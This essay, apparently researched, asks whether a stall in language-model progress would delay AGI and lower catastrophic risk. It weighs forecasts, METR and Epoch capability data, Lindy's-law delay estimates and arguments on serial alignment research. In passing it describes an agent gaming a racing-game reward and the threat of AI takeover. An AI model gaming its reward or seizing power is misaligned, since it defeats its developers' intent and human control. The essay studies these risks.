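# Would a Delay to AGI Caused by Stalled Language Models Lower Catastrophic Risk?

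## What is the argument that a stall would make AI less dangerous?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, from programming and research to running a company. Several large technology companies are trying to build it, and some of their employees think it could lead to human extinction. Most of the effort goes into large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs can lead to AGI. Those who doubt it often conclude that the danger is smaller, because if the companies are pursuing the wrong approach, AGI is further off than they think and the world has more years to prepare.

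People can easily move from a technical forecast to a judgment about risk without noticing. Checking that step requires clearly defined terms, because people in this debate use the same words for different things.

The term "AGI" causes the most confusion. The definition above follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science written for policymakers, which describes a hypothetical system that "equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines it as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, define it as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable work, for about what a human would cost or less. A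 system could meet DeepMind's definition years before it met the others, so a forecast of when AGI will arrive means little unless the forecaster specifies the definition.

An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behavior comes from a huge set of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train it to predict text, then to follow instructions, reason in steps and use tools such as a web browser.

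A paradigm is the family of designs and training methods that a field builds on at a given time. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind describe the current one as pretraining on large amounts of human-made data, followed by several further stages of training, which produce a model with frozen parameters that stops learning once people start using it. They report a "relatively broad consensus" that this recipe, exactly as it stands, will not reach human-level AGI. Models built this way lack, for example, long-lasting memory and the ability to keep learning on the job. But large research communities are already working on those gaps with the most advanced models, so Genewein and colleagues count the likely fixes as evolutions of the current paradigm. They reserve the term "paradigm shift" for completely new architectures or new ways of optimizing a network.

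What counts as a stall depends on where that line falls. Here, a stall means that LLMs never gain some ability that AGI needs, even if they keep improving at other things. LLMs would have stalled, for example, if they proved harder theorems every year but never learned to pick up an unfamiliar job by doing it, and a system built on other principles did. It would not be a stall if a company added lasting memory to an LLM and the result was AGI. A stall also differs from a plateau in which AI progress as a whole levels off near today's abilities, which is one of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s scenarios for 2030. A paradigm-driven delay is the extra time before AGI that a stall causes, and the successor paradigm is whatever kind of AI finally gets there.

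Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It already often fails in small ways. In one well-known experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for scoring points in a racing game, and it learned to circle the course collecting points without finishing the race. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or a disaster of similar scale. The main worry is that a system could have the same fault as the racing agent and be more capable than the people trying to correct it.

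### The inference and its premises

Written out in full, the comforting argument has four premises.

1. LLMs will not reach AGI.
2. AGI will therefore arrive later than it would have if LLMs were enough.
3. People will use the extra years to prepare.
4. Preparation lowers the chance that AGI, when it comes, leads to catastrophe.

The conclusion is that a stall makes a catastrophe less likely.

Brookings, a Washington think tank, published a version of this argument in July 2025. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) first cites signs of slowing progress. Training ever larger models had begun to bring smaller returns, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was only a "modest" improvement that still made up answers about 37% of the time. The article then cites a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional body,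 in which 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. It concludes that general intelligence "seems remote" and that "there is still plenty of time to address the problem of aligning superintelligence" (AI far beyond human ability).

The article treats the danger as real but distant. It calls alignment a "major unsolved problem", describes building generally intelligent systems before some progress on it as "extremely risky", and says that research on misalignment "can and should continue".

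Some of the evidence is now out of date. In mid-2025 Brookings wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of a normal human technician. Genewein and colleagues, in a version of their study revised late in 2026, list AI runs that found a blowup proof for a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. They say the automation of AI research has "only just begun". A stall looks less likely now than when the article came out, but the reasoning doesn't depend on those facts, and anyone who expects LLMs to fall short for some other reason can still use it.

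The second premise doesn't follow from the first, even with newer evidence about LLMs. The survey question was about scaling up current approaches, so the answers don't estimate how long a different approach would take. Brookings itself mentions several groups that favor alternatives. Some want to bring back symbolic reasoning, in which programs manipulate explicit rules and concepts, and others want systems that learn from acting in the world. If AGI needs one of these, the delay lasts as long as that research takes. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this objection in a 2026 essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, but argues that a long delay doesn't follow, since the new paradigm might come soon.

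The argument assumes that people will use the extra time to prepare, but expecting a delay can lead them to prepare less. The Brookings article, for example, concludes that there is "plenty of time" and advises policymakers and AI researchers to devote "the bulk of their time and energy" to more urgent harms. That may be sound advice about those harms, but a government that follows it will do less of the preparation that was supposed to make the delay valuable. In response, the article says only that ordinary work on the misalignment of today's models might provide "valuable clues" for later.

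A stronger case for the last two premises comes from people who worry about AI takeover, meaning AI systems seizing power from humans. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a note from the research organization Forethought, compares how much good people can do if AGI comes soon with how much they can do if it comes late. It treats as important the argument that takeover is more likely if AGI comes soon. It adds that a later arrival lets those working on the problem build up resources before the critical period and better understand what to do. Whether people would use the extra time this way is an empirical question, and the note's argument is mostly about a community that already wants to.

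Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also requires that nothing else worsens enough during the delay to cancel the gain. This assumption usually goes unstated. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) names war and a hardware overhang as factors that could raise AI risk, and the enhancement of human cognition as one that could lower it. An overhang is a stock of unused computing power or know-how that lets a new method advance abruptly once somebody finds it. A longer delay gives all three factors more time to develop.

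### A delay that nobody chose

Much of the intuition that delay is good comes from thinking about deliberate pauses. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to "pause giant AI experiments" for at least six months and use the time to agree on safety rules. Companies in such a pause choose to stop doing something that works, whereas in a stall they keep trying but their methods don't get them to AGI.

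François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize, a contest built around tests of machine reasoning, thinks something like this has already happened. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, reports him saying that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". His complaint was that the whole industry has overindulged in LLMs. If Chollet is right, OpenAI has given the world more time before AGI than any campaign for a pause has, even though it was trying to speed up progress.

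Nobody chooses a stall, so nobody attaches conditions to it. People who impose a pause can say what the time is for and what must be true before work resumes, but a stall has no plan or end date. It ends when somebody finds the missing ability, and Genewein and colleagues call predicting true paradigm shifts "near impossible". People living through a stall may not recognize it, since models would still be getting better at most things. Researchers would know only that AGI hadn't arrived yet, so they couldn't plan a fifteen-year program as they could if they knew it was fifteen years away.

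Work on AI would continue during a stall, which would not restrict research or the building of data centers as a government pause could. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on AI hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute", the amount of useful computation available once better software counts as extra hardware. If investors lost patience in a stall and spending stopped growing, the other two trends would still, on their conservative estimate, cut the cost of running a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten.

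Not all of that would help a successor. Tricks that make LLMs cheaper might be useless for a different design, but better chips would probably still help unless the new design needed special hardware. If computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, it grows nearly sixtyfold in ten years. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander expects that any leading company willing to bet on a new paradigm could quickly supply it with existing computing power.

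One clear advantage of a stall over a pause is that nobody can cheat. A company or country that agrees to a pause has to trust its rivals to stop too, whereas a technical barrier holds up every developer, including those that would never have agreed. The protection lasts until one developer overcomes the barrier, and it may not tell the others.

The last difference is what comes afterward. When a pause ends, companies can go back to the same kind of system, which safety researchers will have had time to study. A stall, by definition, ends with a different kind of system. Genewein and colleagues speculate that it could be a system that learns by trial and error from the very start of training, one with an explicit model of the world, or a network of brain-like "spiking" neurons on special chips. Safety researchers can't run experiments on a system that nobody has invented, and some people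 who expect LLMs to fall short think the replacement would be more dangerous.

### Risk by a date and risk given AGI

People often estimate the danger from AI as a single number, their "p(doom)". One commenter on the forum post *stop talking about p doom* proposed splitting it into the probability of AGI and the probability of doom if AGI arrives. The split matters here because a delay affects the two probabilities differently.

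Risk by a date is the chance that an AI catastrophe happens before, say, the end of 2040. Risk given AGI is the chance of catastrophe on the assumption that AGI gets built, whenever that is. If the only catastrophes in question come from AGI, and they come soon after it, then

risk by 2040 = chance of AGI by 2040 × risk given AGI.

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that news of a stall lowers the chance of AGI by 2040 from 90% to 50%.

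| | LLMs are enough | Stall |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2040 | 90% | 50% |
| Risk given AGI | 20% | 20% |
| Risk by 2040 | 18% | 10% |
| Eventual risk, if AGI is certain to come | 20% | 20% |

The stall cuts the risk by 2040 almost in half but leaves the eventual risk unchanged, because it only moves some of the danger past 2040. The delay is still valuable because it gives people alive in the meantime those extra years. The eventual risk falls only if the 20% chance of catastrophe given AGI falls, which depends on the premises about preparation, or if there is a real chance that AGI never arrives. If that chance were 5%, the eventual risk would be 19%.

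When money depended on the estimates, funders have kept the probability of AGI by a given date separate from the probability of catastrophe given AGI. Schukraft and Favaloro ran an essay contest that asked separately about the probability of AGI by 2043 and the probability of existential catastrophe through loss of control, given AGI by 2070. The Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until the exchange collapsed in 2022, had already answered almost the same two questions. It put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20% and the chance of catastrophe given AGI by 2070 at 15%. Multiplying them gives a risk of about 3% by 2043. The fund also said its thinking would change significantly if the chance of AGI by 2043 were as low as 10% or as high as 45%. With the 15% held fixed, those figures give risks of 1.5% and 6.75%. The multiplication assumes that AGI arriving by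 2043 would be exactly as dangerous as AGI arriving by 2070, which is the point in dispute.

Public arguments often confuse when AGI will arrive with how dangerous it would be. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, quoted that estimate and told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. The two statements are compatible, since Hubinger's decade runs until 2036. Marcus, a longtime critic of LLMs, also wrote that AI is not superintelligent yet, "though presumably true eventually", which leaves open what would happen then. Marcus also argues that nobody has explained convincingly how a superintelligent machine with a motive to take over would manage to kill everyone. That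 is a reason to think AGI would be less dangerous, but it would apply equally if AGI were due next year.

From here on, "risk" means risk given AGI unless a date is stated. Whether a stall would lower that risk depends on how long it delayed AGI, how much of that time alignment researchers and governments used, and how much of what they learned from LLMs still applied to the successor. It also depends on whether the successor was easier or harder to make safe, and on what else went wrong during the delay.

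## How likely is a stall, and how long would the delay last?

The comforting argument assumes that LLMs will fall short of AGI. Evidence from 2026 counts against that assumption but doesn't settle the matter, because the most striking results come from work that a computer can check.

### Signs that LLMs are still advancing

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks. If the doubling continued, models would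 reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in about 22 months.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But an error as large as the usual difference between two human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

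Researchers also track the pretraining loss, a model's error at predicting text. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss is better. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of this loss, measured on its own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-3.5 therefore typically gave the correct next fragment a 37% chance, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%.

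Most of that improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis of 13 OpenAI models, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with his own company's curve, which also falls over time.

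The bend in OpenAI's curve may have a less dramatic explanation. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so a backlog of ordinary human research and unused computing power may have been put to use all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a suspicion that the shape is an artifact of measurement, though he doubts it. Either explanation would weaken the case that progress has permanently sped up, but neither suggests that LLMs are running out of room to improve.

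LLMs can keep improving when pretraining slows, so the flat part of the curve is also weak evidence of a stall. Mowshowitz notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But models improved a great deal in those years because companies had found another source of progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial, error and reward. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The disappointing GPT-4.5, which Brookings cited as a sign of slowing progress, came out during this flat stretch. Brookings was right that pretraining had slowed, but the slowdown was a poor guide to what LLMs would do next.

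The most famous results are in mathematics. A mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that the proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that the Lean community confirmed it. Even if LLMs can only recombine what people have already written, as skeptics used to say, recombination goes much further than most of those skeptics expected.

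### What the models still lack

Someone who expects a stall can accept all of these results. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta to found AMI Labs because he considers LLMs a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In October he repeated in Seoul that the next breakthrough won't come from LLMs. According to a Chinese account of the speech (IT之家, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026), he said that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. His evidence was that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet no company has built a car that drives itself everywhere. He proposes "world models", systems that learn physical cause and effect and use it to predict the results of their own actions.

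LeCun's view therefore predicts the mathematical successes, and more of them wouldn't refute it. But AGI, as defined here, concerns cognitive work, and an AI that couldn't drive a car or fold laundry could still run a company or design a weapon. A lack of physical understanding would cause a stall only if much office and laboratory work required that understanding, and LeCun's driving example doesn't show that it does.

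Tests of realistic office work give more direct evidence. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six leading models met the standard for an employee. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

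The gap is closing for at least one company's models. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. In November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra was still at 65%. One jump of 17 points isn't a trend, and the last few points may be the hardest. Still, when an Epoch researcher had earlier tried to hand his job to AI, the models failed every task.

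METR's results show a similar pattern. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models were rated "borderline above the bar" on test design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

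The weakness seems to come from how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure, which a computer can do millions of times by checking proofs or running programs. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, says in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) that an AI learning to run a profitable café by this method would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Epoch AI has found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

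If companies can't find a substitute for automatic checking, horizons measured on checkable tasks are a poor guide to performance on the rest of a job. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based estimates for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. In Naam's reconstruction, the leading model in September should have handled 26.7-hour tasks at that rate, which is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes. Naam discusses the objections that some of the tasks people gave the models may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be ahead of both companies, but neither would easily account for a gap that large.

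Even a perfect record of AI progress wouldn't show how much more is needed to reach AGI. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale of AI ability on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as a degree is on a thermometer, so claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" have no firm basis. Ord similarly argues that even if METR's trend continues perfectly, nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AGI.

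This evidence makes a stall less likely than not, but still quite possible. LLMs have real gaps, though most of those measured more than once have narrowed. A stall would also require every attempt to fix LLMs to fail, including any new way of training them on work that computers can't check. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) already calls the newest Claude "almost" AGI, although his definition covers only tasks done on a computer and leaves out most actual jobs. The chance of a stall could reasonably be put at 15% or at 40%, but 80%, which is roughly what some people infer from the survey that Brookings cited, would be hard to defend.

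### Alexander's estimate of the wait

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander estimates how long the search for a successor might take if language models do stall. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has, and applies it to the time since the last comparable breakthrough.

The rule follows from one assumption: that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between the last breakthrough and the next. Suppose T years have passed since the last one. For the wait to last more than another t years, the T years so far must make up less than T/(T + t) of the whole gap. If every position in the gap is equally likely, the probability of that is the fraction itself:

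chance of still waiting after t years = T / (T + t)

Setting this to one half gives t = T, so the median wait equals the time already elapsed. Setting it to three quarters gives t = T/3, so there is a 25% chance that the breakthrough comes within a third of the time already elapsed.

Alexander considers two sizes of breakthrough. One is the transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that LLMs use. The other is modern deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, which he dates to 2010. As of 2026, T is 9 for the transformer and 16 for deep learning.

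| Chance that the next such advance has come | As big as the transformer (T = 9) | As big as deep learning (T = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | about 5 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

Alexander emphasizes the top row. A person who is sure that AGI needs another breakthrough as big as the transformer, or even as big as deep learning, should still allow a 25% chance that it arrives within three to five years. People who think LLMs will lead to AGI expect to wait about that long.

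The bottom rows of the same table could support the hope of a long delay. The formula gives a transformer-sized advance a 25% chance of taking more than 27 years, and its tail is so heavy that the average wait is infinite. Alexander treats the formula's figures as an upper bound because he thinks AI research is speeding up, so whether the bottom rows deserve any weight depends on how strong his reasons are for expecting faster progress.

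### Testing the estimate

The result depends heavily on the choice of milestone. Alexander's list also includes the multilayer perceptron, an early kind of layered network, which he dates to 1967. If the missing idea is that fundamental, T is 59, so the median wait is 59 years, and there is only a 25% chance that the idea arrives within about 20 years. The most recent milestone on the list is chain of thought, from 2024, in which a model reasons at length before answering. An advance of that size would have a median wait of two years, but it would probably count as an improvement to LLMs, which would mean they had not stalled.

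Alexander's two middle cases fit the best-known skeptics reasonably well. LeCun thinks the first AGIs may use deep learning without being LLMs, which suggests an advance about as big as the transformer. Gary Marcus expects that deep learning will need to be combined with something else, which sounds more like an advance on the scale of deep learning itself. But Lindy's law estimates the time until *some* advance of a given size. That advance might not supply the ability LLMs lack, or AGI could need two such advances.

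Named inventions may be the wrong things to count. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of training recipes and datasets, each typical of a year between 2019 and 2025. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes, including changes to network design, had made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Their experiments used little computing power and fairly easy tests, so the ratio may differ for large models. If the ratio holds even roughly, a successor to language models would need good data as well as a clever design. A system that learned from video or from acting in the world would need its own equivalent of the years of work spent cleaning up text, and an estimate based on Lindy's law doesn't include that time.

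Later ideas may also be harder to find than earlier ones. Alexander replies that fields attract more researchers as they grow, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. But on his list, 43 years separate the multilayer perceptron from modern deep learning, and only seven separate deep learning from the transformer. Lindy's law fits this history tolerably well. An observer using it in 1983, 16 years after the multilayer perceptron, would have estimated a 37% chance of waiting at least 27 more years, which is how long modern deep learning took to arrive. Still, the field has gone four decades between major ideas before and could do so again, even though it's now much larger.

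The extra researchers would also have to look for new paradigms. Alexander writes that as long as LLMs keep improving with scale, leading companies "won't risk pursuing" them. He means this as reassurance that progress will continue. In a stall, however, LLMs may keep improving at everything except the stalled abilities, so companies would still earn money from them and have little reason to switch. François Chollet describes the same problem when he complains that the industry overindulges in LLMs.

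If scaling suddenly stopped working, Alexander expects "a few months of confusion" while companies try the proposals they already have. Progress would then resume from where LLMs left off, and the delay might be too short for anyone outside the industry to notice. A visible collapse of LLMs could plausibly lead to AGI sooner than a stall hidden by steady progress.

Once somebody has the idea, developing it also takes time. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly spent on scaling up. Alexander expects scaling to go much faster next time because the computing power already exists. But OpenAI had plenty of money and chips when, by gw's account, it failed for two years to scale up a method it already understood. By outside estimates, the largest training runs take three to four months each, and a company using an unfamiliar design would probably need several attempts. Two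 years from a promising idea to AGI seems a reasonable guess for a well-funded company, and five wouldn't be surprising.

### Could LLMs find their own replacement?

Alexander's other reason for expecting a faster search is that AI systems will help with it. People made earlier breakthroughs without that help, so the next gap between breakthroughs might be shorter than past ones.

METR investigated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, with unusual access to the company's internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible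 range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of that acceleration to AI. At OpenAI, the share of tasks lasting two to four hours that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably help bring an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

The cause of Anthropic's speed-up is open to dispute. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun that year, observes that OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025, so its acceleration may be the same one-time gain from reasoning training, a year later. The redacted evidence may rule this out, but outsiders can't check.

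Even if METR is right, it measured a speed-up in improving LLMs, which is a different job from finding a replacement for them. Ord argues that AI research also involves deciding which experiments to run, noticing important conceptual problems and inventing new designs, and that current systems haven't demonstrated these abilities. He was impressed when an AI disproved a famous conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős by connecting two areas that nobody had known were related. But he considers proving a stated claim a lesser achievement than choosing what to study or inventing a concept such as information theory. Epoch similarly found that models reuse existing ideas in research tasks.

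Suppose half the time needed to find a successor to language models goes to writing code and running experiments, and the other half depends on people having ideas. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times as fast, the whole search takes 55% as long, and a nine-year delay shrinks to about five years. Making them a thousand times as fast would save only a few more months, because the thinking alone takes four and a half years.

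How much LLMs help therefore depends on why they stalled. If they lack the understanding of the physical world that LeCun says they need, they could still be excellent research assistants, able to design networks, prove theorems about them and test thousands of variants. If they lack originality or judgment about what is worth trying, they lack what the search for a new paradigm requires. The second kind of stall would last longer, and Epoch's tests suggest that it is more likely. Even then, LLMs could help test people's ideas. Many proposals for new paradigms haven't been tested at large scale because engineers are scarce, and LLMs already reduce the engineering work needed.

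### A range of delays

Forecasts of advanced AI offer a check on these figures. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives his own probabilities for "transformative AI", which he defines as AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and is powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned. This threshold differs from AGI as defined here and is probably higher. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years.

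Ord gives such a wide range mainly because well-informed people disagree and are each unsure themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and is a leading proponent of early dates, has a median estimate of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Even so, his 80% interval extends past 2050. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

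In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord gave the same median and said that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, though he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. He argued that companies can't keep increasing their spending on computing power at the recent rate, and that human-written data is limited. If scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, that may be a sign that AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough. By that reasoning, the world might not recognize a stall until it had lasted most of a decade.

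Ord's range is similar to the one Alexander's formula gives. With T set to 12 years, which puts the median in 2038, Lindy's law gives an 80% interval from a little over 1 year to 108 years. Ord used a different method, and his range covers worlds in which LLMs succeed as well as worlds in which LLMs stall. The similarity suggests that the long tail isn't just a product of Lindy's law, though it doesn't confirm either estimate.

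Converting these numbers into a delay also requires an estimate of when LLMs would otherwise have reached AGI. Suppose they would have reached it in 2030, Kokotajlo's median, and a new paradigm needs two years of development after its discovery. The delay is then the wait for the discovery, plus those two years, minus the four years LLMs would have taken. If the discovery comes within two years, there is no delay. The table calculates the delay for Alexander's two cases, first at the historical pace and then with AI making the search twice as fast.

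| Advance needed, and speed of the search | 25% chance of a delay shorter than | Median delay | 25% chance of a delay longer than | Chance of more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the transformer, historical pace | 1 year | 7 years | 25 years | 29% |
| Like the transformer, twice as fast | no delay | 2.5 years | 11.5 years | 17% |
| Like deep learning, historical pace | about 3 years | 14 years | 46 years | 42% |
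| Like deep learning, twice as fast | less than 1 year | 6 years | 22 years | 27% |

The median delays run from about 2 to 14 years, and the evidence is consistent with anything from no delay to several decades. If LLMs would have taken until 2035 to reach AGI even without a stall, every delay in the table longer than five years shrinks by five. If the missing idea is more fundamental than deep learning, the delays are much longer than these figures. As Ord emphasizes, the world would also change a great deal during the delay. A government or research program that relied on a stall for 20 extra years would probably run out of time, and one that planned for 5 to 10 would still face a substantial chance of getting less.

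## Do extra years produce more alignment progress?

A delay of five or ten years makes AGI safer only if researchers learn things in that time that they would otherwise have learned too late. Even if everything they learn from LLMs would still apply to the successor paradigm, people disagree about how much an extra year would help, because they disagree about what holds alignment research back. If the field lacks people, money can substitute for time, but it can't if some steps have to follow one another. If the main obstacle is that nobody has an AGI to study, researchers may achieve little while they wait for one.

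### Research that nobody can hurry

Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that the scarce resource is serial time, the calendar time needed for research steps that must follow one another. Extra researchers cannot shorten it. In his simplified model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 fall into four chunks of 25 years, in which each step depends on the last. Different people could work on the four chunks at the same time, but adding more people would not finish any chunk in less than 25 years.

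In this model, delay helps only if it gives the serial work time to finish. Delaying AGI from year 10 to year 20 makes no difference, because the serial work would still be unfinished and alignment would fail however many people took part. Delaying it from year 24 to year 26 allows alignment to succeed, provided that somebody also does the parallel work. Soares uses the model against colleagues who justify speeding up AI by the safety research they do along the way. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer makes alignment fail, even if doing so yields all 900 years of parallel research.

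He presents the numbers as a toy example, and nobody knows how long the serial work would really take. Given that uncertainty, each extra year adds some chance of finishing in time. If the work were equally likely to take any length of time from 5 to 45 years, each extra year in that range would add 2.5 percentage points, and a seven-year stall within it would add 17.5. Someone who thinks the work takes 60 years would expect the same stall to add nothing.

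Soares expects alignment research to require long sequences of steps because theoretical fields have developed that way. In his view, Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry both required someone to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. Fields also tend to form around slightly wrong ideas, and it takes a new generation, trained in those ideas but not attached to them, to find better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough no matter how many people join. He considers work on the theory of minds and goals mostly serial, and observation of how today's models behave mostly parallel, since thousands of people can do it at once.

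His examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, where progress may be unusually hard to divide among people. Engineers can often go faster with more staff, as they have in wartime. Defenders of the serial view answer that engineers need to know roughly what they are building, and that nobody yet knows this for alignment. But aligning the first AGI may not require a complete theory of alignment. If rough methods can align a system of about human ability, that system could help align a slightly stronger one, and the theory could come later.

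In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord accepted in 2014 that some research needs many successive stages, much as builders must finish one floor of a skyscraper before starting the next. But this was the reason for starting work early that he was "least certain of", and the examples he knew from business covered "a couple of years at most". If alignment is similar, researchers could finish the serial part even if AGI came soon, and the extra time from a stall would add little to that part. Business projects are a poor comparison for the work Soares has in mind, though, because managers generally know what the finished product should do. Ord's doubt is a good reason not to treat 25 years as an estimate, but it doesn't show that two years would be enough.

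### Whether researchers "stack"

Soares has a second reason for thinking that adding researchers can't substitute for extra years. In his experience, alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large doesn't finish in about a quarter of the time. Each newcomer with enough vision to lead goes off in a new direction, so adding one doesn't speed up the others. Good assistants and support staff might double a leading researcher's speed. Soares says he tried several ways of getting leading researchers to pursue one direction together, and failed.

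He illustrates the problem with another toy model, in which every leader's approach would succeed after 30 years of study, so a hundred leaders would still need 30 years. He concedes that real approaches take different lengths of time, so adding people helps at least a little.

It could help a lot. Suppose each approach would succeed after some number of years between 10 and 50, with every length equally likely and each approach independent of the others. The average time until the first of n approaches succeeds is then

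10 + 40 / (n + 1) years.

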